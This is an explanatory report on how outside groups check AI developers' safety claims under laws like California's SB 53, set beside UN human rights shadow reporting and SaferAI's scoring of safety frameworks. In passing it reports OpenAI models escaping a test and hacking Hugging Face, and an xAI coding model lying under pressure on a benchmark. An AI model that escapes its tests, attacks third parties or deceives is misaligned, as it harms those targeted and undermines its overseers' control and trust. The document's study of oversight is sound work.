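# Independent counter-reports on AI developers' safety claims

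## What developers publish about safety, and who can dispute it

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They publish documents about how dangerous their models might be and what they are doing about it. These documents are largely self-assessments, in which the company chooses the tests, decides what would count as a bad result, and judges whether its model is safe enough to release. A counter-report is a published assessment by an outside body that checks, grades or disputes such claims. Nonprofits, researchers and campaign groups write counter-reports, much as human rights organisations have long responded to governments' own reports on their treaty compliance.

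Developers now use the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the statute, defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

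### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which levels of capability or risk count as thresholds, and what it will do when a model crosses one, such as strengthening safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI defines three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives help comparable to public resources, or some technical assistance with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well defended target. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well defended critical systems with no human involved.

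Before a release, OpenAI runs tests with preset score levels, gathers other evidence such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and then makes a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has reached a new tier. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises to hold the model back until further safeguards reduce that risk. It has not yet set tiers for manipulation, and it calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

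A system card comes out with a particular model and reports its safety tests and safeguards; some companies call theirs a model card. OpenAI published one in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group The Midas Project, sets two passages of the card side by side. In the introduction OpenAI announces the safeguards that go with the rating. On page 29 it acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the standard in its framework. (The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking California law over the release.)

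A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its current models are. Anthropic's first was a pilot that covered the state of risk in early summer 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and fuller editions followed in February and August 2026. In the 186-page August edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model that it has no plans to release. Developers don't need to publish a system card for a model they never release, so a risk report may be the only place where outsiders learn that it exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted the value of these reports but changed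 his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with revealing a good deal that it did not have to, "some of it rather alarming".

### The parts of a safety claim

Most published safety claims have the same five parts, though companies seldom present them in order. xAI, which makes the Grok models, gave an unusually clear example in August 2025. According to Gallagher, it published a framework with a numerical limit on dishonesty, and a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1.

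| Part of the claim | xAI's version |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold | No deployment if the model lies more than 50% of the time |
| Test | MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions |
| Result | 71.9% |
| Judgement | The limit does not apply, because the model is for coding |
| Safeguard | Withholding the model, which xAI did not do |

It takes no expertise to see that 71.9% is more than 50%, so the dispute is only about the judgement. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a bigger worry when a model acts on its own, as coding models do, than when it only chats. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That is so close to 50% that the details of how xAI ran the test matter a good deal.

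Other claims depend much more on judgment. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic assessed whether AI was speeding up its own research enough to call for extra safeguards. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that research was going significantly faster with AI's help, but that Anthropic did not believe it was going twice as fast. No single score can be compared with the threshold. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to separate strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic kept its rating at "low", with less confidence than before. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute an estimate, and most of the material behind it is held inside the company.

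The safeguard can also fail when everything above it in the table is sound. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers, which are filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web found in the August report that until April 2026 the filters did not cover 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its past rating for that risk once it did.

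### What a critic can dispute, and with what evidence

The simplest complaint is that a promised document does not exist or came late. To make it, a critic needs the promise, the release date and the company's website. xAI's first draft framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and according to Gallagher, the fuller version came six months after xAI's own deadline. A company can still reply that a product is only an update to an older model, and SB 53 leaves each large developer to describe in its own framework when a model has been modified enough to need new disclosures.

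To show that a company broke its own rule, a critic needs the exact wording in force on the day of the release and a record of what the company then did. Companies revise their frameworks, so someone has to track the old versions, which The Midas Project does on a public dashboard called Watchtower. The record of conduct often comes from the company's own system card, so critics can make their case without inside access, and the argument tends to be about wording. OpenAI defended its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its framework's language ambiguous. Two outside readers, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the language was clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a model ships.

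Some breaches leave no public trace. An outsider could hardly have discovered the gap in Anthropic's filters, for example. Evidence of such breaches has to come from the company or from someone who works there. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a violation to the state attorney general.

Showing that the evidence fails to support the conclusion is harder. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list what public documents usually leave out: the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, and whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. A critic can fill some of these gaps by testing the released model, but those tests provide evidence only about the public product. Checking claims about a company's internal research or monitoring requires access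 to internal information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had some of this access when it assessed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, limits what public readers can check. In its report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic says it cut text that could help people misuse the model, or that would expose commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Both reasons are reasonable, but although public readers can still judge whether the argument is coherent, they can't check some of the facts it relies on.

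To judge whether the rule itself is good enough, a critic needs a standard or evidence from outside the company's own documents: a rival's framework, practice in an older industry, criteria like those the French nonprofit SaferAI uses to score frameworks, or an accident that the rule did not prevent. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. In Gallagher's reading, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed it would probably find that it had, but would learn very little from that.

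Tougher safety rules may make the evidence worse if they tempt a company to misread its own tests, at least while the company does the measuring. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls. The policy analyst Dean Ball worries instead that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write good technical standards. Gallagher accepts that and looks to accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision and companies do not write the rules for their own audits.

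### Where the obligations come from

Developers made their first general promise about safety at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. According to Gallagher, each of the major US developers agreed there to maintain and follow a safety framework, with tiers of risk that would trigger specific safeguards. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, so critics can respond to a breach only by publicizing it. The commitments are useful to critics mainly as a dated record of what developers promised.

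SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, made much of this a legal requirement in California in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, which they can do in a system card. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their framework. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

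These provisions are more useful to critics who can show that a document is missing or a rule was broken than to those who dispute a company's conclusions or the quality of its rules. A company can be penalised up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or breaking its own rules. A poorly supported conclusion is unlawful only if the statement was materially false or misleading, and the developer has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The law leaves the quality of the rules almost entirely to the company. A framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds and the use of third parties, but the developer picks the thresholds and may weaken them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the law exempts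 these summaries from public records requests.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a counter-report that alleges a breach of SB 53 is in practice a petition to that office. In September 2026 the California Attorney General's Office announced, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it had subpoenaed OpenAI over an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident exposed a gap in the statute, which counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin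 (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say the law is designed to trust companies to devise their own practices while government bodies verify them, and they think California still has to build up the verification side.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its central duty, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), is that large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version cut the maximum penalties tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must register with the state by the day the law takes effect, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General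 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state's attorney general was setting up a team to enforce it. Illinois has enacted a similar law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. In March 2026, however, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In Europe, companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Signatories agree to write and follow a safety and security framework, an obligation similar to California's. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both jurisdictions, but for the European Code the document is a public summary of a longer one, so outside critics there are working from the summary. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the European Commission fine developers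 of general-purpose models from August 2026.

### Counter-reports, audits, government tests and news

Several other kinds of outside scrutiny resemble a counter-report, but they differ in ways that affect how much weight a reader should give each. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a third party verifying a company's claims and judging its practices against a standard, using deep access to confidential information. A company that commissions an audit usually has a say in the terms, and Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. A US state act described by the GW Regulatory Studies Center now requires assessment by an independent third party. An auditor under such an act answers to a legal standard, whereas a counter-report requires no one's request or agreement.

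Government bodies test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined some before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. This testing is probably worth more to the public than most published criticism. But it depends on the developer handing the model over early, and because it concerns the model's behaviour, it does not show whether the company kept its promises.

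A counter-report has to go through a company's claims one by one, unlike a news investigation, which aims to establish what happened, often through confidential sources. Readers of a counter-report should be able to find each claim in the developer's document, see the standard that the critic applied, and check the reasoning that connects the two. METR's reviews of Anthropic are close to auditing because the company gave METR access to its files. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence that the public cannot see, and there readers have to take METR's word in addition to Anthropic's.

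## Shadow reports to United Nations human rights committees

Human rights groups were disputing governments' self-assessments decades before AI developers began to publish their own. A government that ratifies one of the nine main United Nations human rights treaties has to report every few years on how it is carrying out the treaty, and governments tend to present their own record favourably. A committee of independent experts, known as a treaty body, reviews each report. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) can send the committee a shadow report to supplement or contradict the government's account. De Vries and Droesen (2015) note in their manual for NGOs, *The Human Rights Alternative Reporting Cycle*, that the UN's official term for a shadow report is "alternative report".

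The committees depend on these reports because they have no investigators of their own, but they were slow to accept them. According to *Dissecting Stakeholder Participation in UN Human Rights Treaty Body Activities* (Takata, 2024), the treaties do not specify what information a committee may use, and some early members, mainly from the Eastern bloc, objected to outside sources. NGOs had to contact members privately, and members were advised not to mention NGO documents when questioning a government. The committees officially accepted NGO participation only in the 1990s, the decade in which they also began to publish a collective judgement on each country. According to *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019), a Soviet-led group of members had blocked such judgements throughout the 1980s.

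### The review cycle

The cycle begins with the government's report, usually due every four or five years. NGOs can get involved even at this stage if the government consults the public. In 2017, for example, NGOs took part in consultations on South Africa's first report to the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, according to *Engaging prior to the Treaty Body review*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) in Geneva. A group can also tell the government then that it plans to write a shadow report.

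The committee then sends the government a list of issues, which is a set of written questions. NGOs can suggest questions beforehand. Many governments now use a simplified procedure, in which the list comes first and the government's answers count as its report. Under this procedure, NGOs that want to influence the questions have to write before there is a state report to contradict. This may well give them more influence, since the questions determine what the government has to write about.

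The full shadow report is due a few weeks before the committee meets to review the country. ISHR's *Participation of civil society/NHRIs in the States parties reporting procedure* (2023) lists the deadlines that applied in July 2023 and a change planned for 2024. The table gives the deadlines in weeks before the relevant meeting.

| Committee | Information for the list of issues | Shadow report for the review |
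| --- | --- | --- |
| Human Rights Committee (civil and political rights) | 8 | 4 |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 10 | 4 |
| Racial discrimination | 12 | 3 |
| Discrimination against women | 4 (6 from 2024) | 4 (6 from 2024) |
| Torture | 15–20 | 4 |
| Rights of the child | 12 | 3 |
| Migrant workers | 4 | 4 |
| Persons with disabilities | 3 (16 under the simplified procedure) | 3 |
| Enforced disappearances | 12 | 4 |

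NGO calendars such as ILGA's *UN Treaty Bodies deadlines* list the dates these rules set for each country. Child Rights Connect, a network of children's rights groups, told NGOs to write by 1 August 2026 if they wanted to influence the questions for Australia, Barbados, Lebanon, and Trinidad and Tobago.

Around the time of the review, NGOs can brief the committee in person. Most of these meetings are closed, but the committees on women's rights and migrant workers hold public ones. NGOs can often also arrange an informal lunchtime briefing, which has no interpreters.

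The committee then questions a government delegation in public, typically over two or three meetings of three hours each, in what the UN calls the constructive dialogue. The member acting as rapporteur for the country points out missing information, conflicts between national law and the treaty, and earlier recommendations the government hasn't acted on. Other members then ask their own questions, often asking the delegation to comment on an allegation from an NGO's report. The delegation replies on the spot or promises a written answer.

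NGOs have no right to speak at this stage, but some national human rights institutions do. These institutions are public bodies, such as human rights commissions and ombudsmen, with a legal mandate to protect rights. Their international alliance accredits them, and those with its top grade, "A status", may address the committees on racial discrimination and on women's rights during the dialogue. The women's rights committee allows them five minutes.

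After the dialogue, the committee publishes concluding observations, which are not legally binding and set out what it welcomes, its concerns and its recommendations. In March 2026 the Human Rights Committee issued findings on five countries, including Andorra, whose government had argued that it does not enforce its criminal ban on abortion. The committee noted this but objected that the ban remained in force and led women to travel abroad, according to Scoop's *UN Human Rights Committee Publishes Findings On Andorra, Canada, Chad, Moldova* (2026).

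Some committees later check what the government has done about the most urgent recommendations. At this stage, the Human Rights Committee accepts up to 3,500 words from an NGO, due 12 weeks before the session. The deadline for its 145th session was 1 December 2025, according to the Center for Global Law and Justice's *Human Rights Committee (ICCPR), Civil Society Submissions Due*. The child rights committee has dropped its follow-up procedure for lack of resources, so an NGO has to wait for the next periodic report to that committee.

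Ecuador's review before the Committee against Torture in 2010 is a fairly clear example of a shadow report's content appearing in a committee's findings. After the government submitted its report in 2009, a local organisation, the Foundation for Integral Rehabilitation of Victims of Violence, responded with a shadow report describing ill-treatment in detention, which contradicted the government's account. The committee met Ecuador's delegation in November 2010, and its concluding observations, published in December, included the same discrepancies. Creamer and Simmons, who describe the case, do not establish whether the committee had received the same information from other sources, or whether conditions in detention improved.

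### What a good shadow report looks like

Writing is only one of the nine steps in de Vries and Droesen's manual, which grew out of a 2013 training course for Kyrgyz and Tajik organisations. The earlier steps are choosing the treaty, planning and research. The later ones are the list of issues, submission, the dialogue, campaigning on the concluding observations and preparing for the next round. An organisation that treats the report as the end product will probably waste most of its effort.

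The standard advice is for a shadow report to follow the treaty article by article, so that a committee member preparing questions on a topic such as prison conditions can find the right page quickly. Each topic usually starts with a definition of the problem, followed by examples and then recommendations. Brevity matters because committee members are unpaid and have a lot to read. In 2010 alone, 92 states submitted 139 reports totaling 11,294 pages, according to *The domestic effectiveness of international human rights monitoring in established democracies* (Krommendijk, 2015).

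Facts need sources, partly because governments look for unsourced claims. After one review, New Zealand's Ministry of Women's Affairs complained in an internal briefing that the committee had given "undue weight" to NGO claims that lacked supporting evidence. Dutch and New Zealand officials told Krommendijk much the same about other committees. Some of this was surely self-defence, as he acknowledges, but an NGO can easily remove that excuse by citing a source for each fact.

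Recommendations need to be precise, because governments can easily accept vague ones without changing anything. In Krommendijk's study, broad recommendations made up the largest group of those that had no effect. One advised Finland to "continue strengthening its legal and institutional mechanisms" against discrimination. Governments usually replied to such advice that they were already doing so. Precise recommendations can fail too. New Zealand's police kept their tasers and the Dutch government kept its euthanasia policy, but a clear refusal gives campaigners something to quote.

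Guides also encourage NGOs to write in coalitions, which pool expertise and spare the committee from reading the same complaint repeatedly. Coalitions can also make a report more credible. No central body vets NGOs, so committee members cannot easily tell how far to trust any one of them, and Takata argues that members should rely on NGO information where several groups agree. If so, a coalition has to be careful, because additional signatures do not corroborate an unverified allegation.

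### Whether committees use shadow reports

NGOs think shadow reports are worth writing. Creamer and Simmons counted shadow reports per state report under four treaties and found growth under all of them, most sharply for civil and political rights and for women's rights. The UN has posted shadow reports reliably only since about 2007, or 2009 for children's rights, so missing earlier files may explain part of the rise. But many reports come from large coalitions, so the count understates how many organisations take part.

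Much of the numerical evidence on whether anyone adopts NGOs' proposals comes from a separate process, the Universal Periodic Review, in which states have reviewed one another's human rights records since 2008. Only governments can make recommendations, but NGOs can send written submissions, which the UN human rights office condenses into a summary for each country. McMahon (2013), in *The Universal Periodic Review*, identified 6,967 NGO recommendations in the summaries for reviews between December 2008 and May 2012. In a sample of 2,448 of these, McMahon's team found that 1,631 (67%) matched recommendations that governments made.

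A general match required only that a government's recommendation deal with the same issue as the NGO's and could reasonably cover what the NGO had asked for. For example, Amnesty International wanted Bahrain to allow demonstrations during elections, and Japan's request that Bahrain guarantee freedom of expression, association and assembly counted as a general match. A specific match had to contain most of the same components, as when Human Rights Watch asked Kazakhstan to cap defamation awards and the Netherlands asked it to limit them. Only 27% of the sample met this stricter test.

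McMahon does not claim that NGOs caused the matches. An NGO and a foreign ministry that look at the same country will often notice the same problems. The 67% would be much more informative alongside a baseline, such as how often NGO proposals for one country match the recommendations made to another, but McMahon gives none. The figure could also understate NGOs' influence, because they lobby embassies directly and those conversations do not appear in the summaries.

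In McMahon's sample, governments under review accepted about 80% of the recommendations that matched NGO proposals, compared with 74% of all recommendations. An earlier study by Lawrence Moss of 16 countries reviewed in 2008 found the opposite pattern, with governments accepting 38% of the recommendations that reflected NGO concerns and 57% of the others. McMahon's sample is much larger, but a high acceptance rate isn't necessarily good news. McMahon suspects that the recommending governments often made NGOs' proposals vaguer before passing them on, which would make them easier to accept and harder to check. Acceptance of matching recommendations also varied widely by subject, with 94% accepted on disability and 66% on freedom of expression.

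Takata tries to avoid the problem of coincidence by counting how often committee members expressly relied on a submission when they questioned a government. The study uses the official records of three recent sessions each of the Human Rights Committee, the committee on racial discrimination and the committee on women's rights. NGOs had sent reports on almost every country, and national human rights institutions on only about half, so Takata compared the two on countries where both had taken part. Members of the women's rights committee tended to give more weight to the national institutions. The other two committees cited both groups about equally often, but the national institutions had sent much less material, so each of their submissions was more likely to be cited.

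Members also named the national institutions but referred to NGOs only collectively. Takata takes this as a sign that members consider the institutions credible individually, and NGOs only when enough of them agree. The institutions have some advantages. Those with A status have passed a review of their independence, they generally have legal powers to inspect premises and obtain documents, and a government can hardly dismiss a body it set up itself. But they are publicly funded and may soften their criticism, while local NGOs tend to have more recent and detailed information.

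A citation is better evidence than a textual match, but it proves only that a member read the submission and found it useful. The committee may still leave the point out of its conclusions. Takata's method also misses many cases, because members often attribute an allegation only to "reliable sources".

### Whether governments act on the recommendations

A committee can adopt an NGO's point word for word without changing anything in the country under review. Krommendijk studied whether committrecommendations had any effect in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, which he chose because he expected the process to work relatively well there. Between 2010 and 2013 he interviewed 175 people, including officials, politicians, judges and NGO staff, and compared their accounts with government papers, parliamentary records and other documents. He counted a recommendation as at least partly effective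 if, for example, a bill referred to it, the government acted soon after it, or campaigners had used it to press for the change. He counted it as evidence against an effect if the government had announced the measure before the recommendation.

He counted more than 1,000 recommendations from the committees and 74 measures since the mid-1990s that resulted at least partly from them. By these counts the success rate was about 6%, and it varied little between the three countries. The rate might be lower in countries with weaker courts and civil society. It could also be higher in some of them, because newer democracies may worry more about their reputation than the Dutch do.

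The best-known success in the study is New Zealand's law on smacking. The child rights committee recommended a ban on corporal punishment in 1997 and again in 2003. At the time, parents charged with assaulting a child could argue that they had used reasonable force to correct the child's behaviour. Three days after the committee adopted its 2003 findings, the Green MP Sue Bradford announced a bill to remove this defence, and she later said the committee had "stirred" her into action. Children's organisations had been campaigning since before 1997, and some of them advised her. Christian groups and much of the public opposed the bill, which took until 2007 to pass. Krommendijk concludes that the committee's recommendations were one influence among many and helped to decide the outcome.

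He similarly concludes that most of the other successful recommendations worked because domestic campaigners took them up. A committee's reputation seems to matter much less. Officials thought best of the Human Rights Committee, but only four measures resulted from its recommendations. Some officials were scathing about the child rights committee, but it accounted for 33 of the 74 measures. Children's groups were well organised and well funded in all three countries. In the Netherlands, members of parliament referred to the child rights committee's findings in 56 parliamentary records, compared with 44 for the other five committees combined.

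Krommendijk's figures weaken this comparison. The child rights committee also made far more recommendations than any other, 401 in all, and 8.1% of them had some effect. The Committee against Torture's recommendations had about the same success rate, 8.2%, with much less campaigning behind them. Krommendijk attributes this to the respect that officials in New Zealand, and to some extent in Finland, had for that committee's expertise. One New Zealand prison official started human rights training for staff after returning from the dialogue. The method is also partly circular, because it counted campaigners' use of a recommendation as one sign that the recommendation had been effective. Domestic campaigning is probably still the main route to change, but these numbers can't show how dominant it is.

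Creamer and Simmons look at many more countries. Earlier studies, including their own, found that countries that take part in reporting and review tend to have better outcomes, notably on torture and women's rights. Creamer and Simmons look for mechanisms that could explain the correlation: officials absorb international norms, governments learn from other countries' experience, domestic groups mobilise, and courts cite the committees' work. State reports under four treaties have generally become more candid and more responsive to earlier criticism. In Latin America, newspaper coverage of reviews on torture and women's rights peaked in the year of the review and stayed above its earlier level the year after.

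Creamer and Simmons caution that this evidence shows favourable conditions for influence but does not prove that influence occurred. Richer states and states that have ratified more treaties are more likely to report, and their human rights records might have improved anyway. However, they also find that undemocratic governments and those with poor records do not systematically avoid reporting, so the correlation is not simply due to states with good records choosing to report.

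### Reprisals, friendly NGOs and missing reports

Criticising a government before a UN committee can be dangerous for people who live under it. Takata advises committees not to name the NGOs they rely on, partly because naming them increases the risk of intimidation and reprisals. The migrant workers committee lets NGOs skip its public meeting and talk to members privately for an hour, to protect the NGOs' information and safety. But a government cannot properly answer a source it cannot identify, and outsiders cannot judge how good the source was.

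Governments can also set up or support organisations that pose as independent NGOs. McMahon reports anecdotal evidence that such groups were active in the Universal Periodic Reviews of China, Venezuela and Cuba. They propose mild recommendations that the government can then accept, which makes civil society look more successful than it is. Nobody has a reliable list of these groups, so McMahon could not remove them from the data. He thinks the effect on the overall totals is limited, but for a single country it could be serious.

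Some governments submit their reports years late or never, which leaves NGOs with no official report to respond to. For a long time this was an effective way to avoid scrutiny. According to Creamer and Simmons, the committees have begun to consider NGO reports even when the government has not submitted one. The NGO loses the chance to expose contradictions in the official account, but the government can no longer prevent a discussion by staying silent.

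### What the process provides

Even an NGO with no influence over its government knows roughly when that government will have to answer questions, and can plan its research, coalition and press work around the date. The UN's financial crisis has made these dates much less dependable. ISHR describes cancelled sessions, cuts in meeting time and, at one committee, a backlog of 54 reports, or nearly five years' delay. The child rights committee has postponed work on the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Romania and Tunisia. In Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), a joint statement from June, NGOs welcomed the committees' use of online meetings but said they were deeply concerned about opportunities to take part.

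The process also provides a common standard, which the government has accepted by ratifying the treaty. A state can exempt itself from particular articles when it ratifies, but it cannot change the rest after an unfavorable review. The committees explain what the articles require in documents called general comments, which NGOs help to shape. When the Human Rights Committee revised its draft general comment on the right of peaceful assembly, members referred to outside submissions 400 times, including 176 references to NGOs and 89 to states, according to Takata. For an earlier comment on the right to life, they referred to states more often than NGOs, 248 times compared with 104.

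Finally, an expert body questions the government in public, and critics of AI developers have no such body. A ministry can leave an NGO's letter unanswered for years, but a delegation in Geneva has to respond to a committee member in some way, and the UN keeps a record of the exchange. Even a poor answer can be useful. When Colombia appeared before the Human Rights Committee in 2016, the French member Olivier de Frouville complained about the "vagueness and evasiveness" of the delegation's replies, and Colombian NGOs have been able to quote him since.

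## SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks

At the 2024 Seoul summit, AI developers agreed only in outline what their safety frameworks would contain, so anyone who wants to grade the frameworks has to supply a more detailed standard. SaferAI took its standard from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades, such as nuclear power and aviation. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the summit. In the paper's March 2026 revision, Anthropic's framework scores highest, at 34%, and the median is 18%.

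Others had already compared these frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for example, lists what the frameworks share, such as conditions for halting development, but doesn't grade them.

### Criteria, grades and raters

SaferAI's 65 criteria fall under four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** is about how a company finds dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet, and how it works out the steps by which they could lead to harm.
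- **Risk analysis and evaluation** is about how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would tell it that stronger safeguards are due.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards and monitoring.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

Within each dimension, the authors set the weights by their own view of what matters most.

Each criterion gets one of seven grades: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one with sparse details gets 25%, and one with a structured approach but important gaps gets 50%. SaferAI made the steps smaller at the ends to distinguish frameworks that never mention a subject from those that barely mention it. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

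One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This is a weaker check than having two people score the same text separately, because a reviewer who can see a proposed grade will probably choose one closer to it. The process also produces no agreement rate for outsiders to examine. SaferAI's published reasoning helps more. It runs to over 100,000 words and includes quotations, so a company that thinks a grade is unfair can find the disputed passage.

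### From one clause to a total

Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. In version 2.0, DeepMind wrote that a safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, from September 2025, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

SaferAI used this clause when it scored criterion 3.2.2.1, which covers how a company makes sure its safeguards don't become too weak without anyone noticing. DeepMind got 50%. It was more explicit than its rivals about monitoring safeguards, but it did not commit to testing them periodically.

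That criterion makes up 40% of the score for monitoring safeguards. Monitoring safeguards makes up 40% of the score for monitoring in general, which is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total. So the clause was worth

50% × 40% × 40% × 50% × 25% = 1%

or one point of DeepMind's 20. Full marks would have added one more point, which is about the distance between DeepMind and Meta.

With 65 criteria, even a very important promise has little effect on the total. Anthropic got 50% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short, which contributed 1.6 points by the same arithmetic. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which many people saw as the core of its framework. Scoring 0% on that criterion, with everything else unchanged, would have lowered its total from 34% to about 33%. The paper scores the May 2025 version of the framework, so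 the highest score in the March revision is for a document Anthropic had already replaced.

### The scores, and how much the weights matter

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
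| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

No company reaches 50% in any of the four dimensions, so no set of weights could bring a company's total to 50%. Given the criteria and the grades, the low totals are fairly robust, but the ranking is much less so. The next table recalculates the top five totals from the rounded dimension scores, with equal weights and with two other reasonable sets of weights.

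| Company | Equal weights | Treatment 40%, others 20% | Governance 10%, others 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 35.6 | 31.3 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 34.2 | 32.9 |
| G42 | 24.3 | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

Giving treatment more weight moves DeepMind ahead of Meta. Giving governance less weight moves OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and drops G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, from third to fifth. The gap between the top two and everyone else remains in both cases.

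G42's third place also warrants caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. G42 scored 90% both for setting up a management risk committee, which no other company clearly had, and for promising annual external audits. Both clauses are in the framework, so the grades may well be right. But a company that takes advice from its future grader is likely to include what the grader looks for, so G42's score is poor evidence that it manages risk better than Meta or DeepMind.

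All twelve frameworks share some gaps. No company states what probability of severe harm it would accept, and none promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model is 6%.

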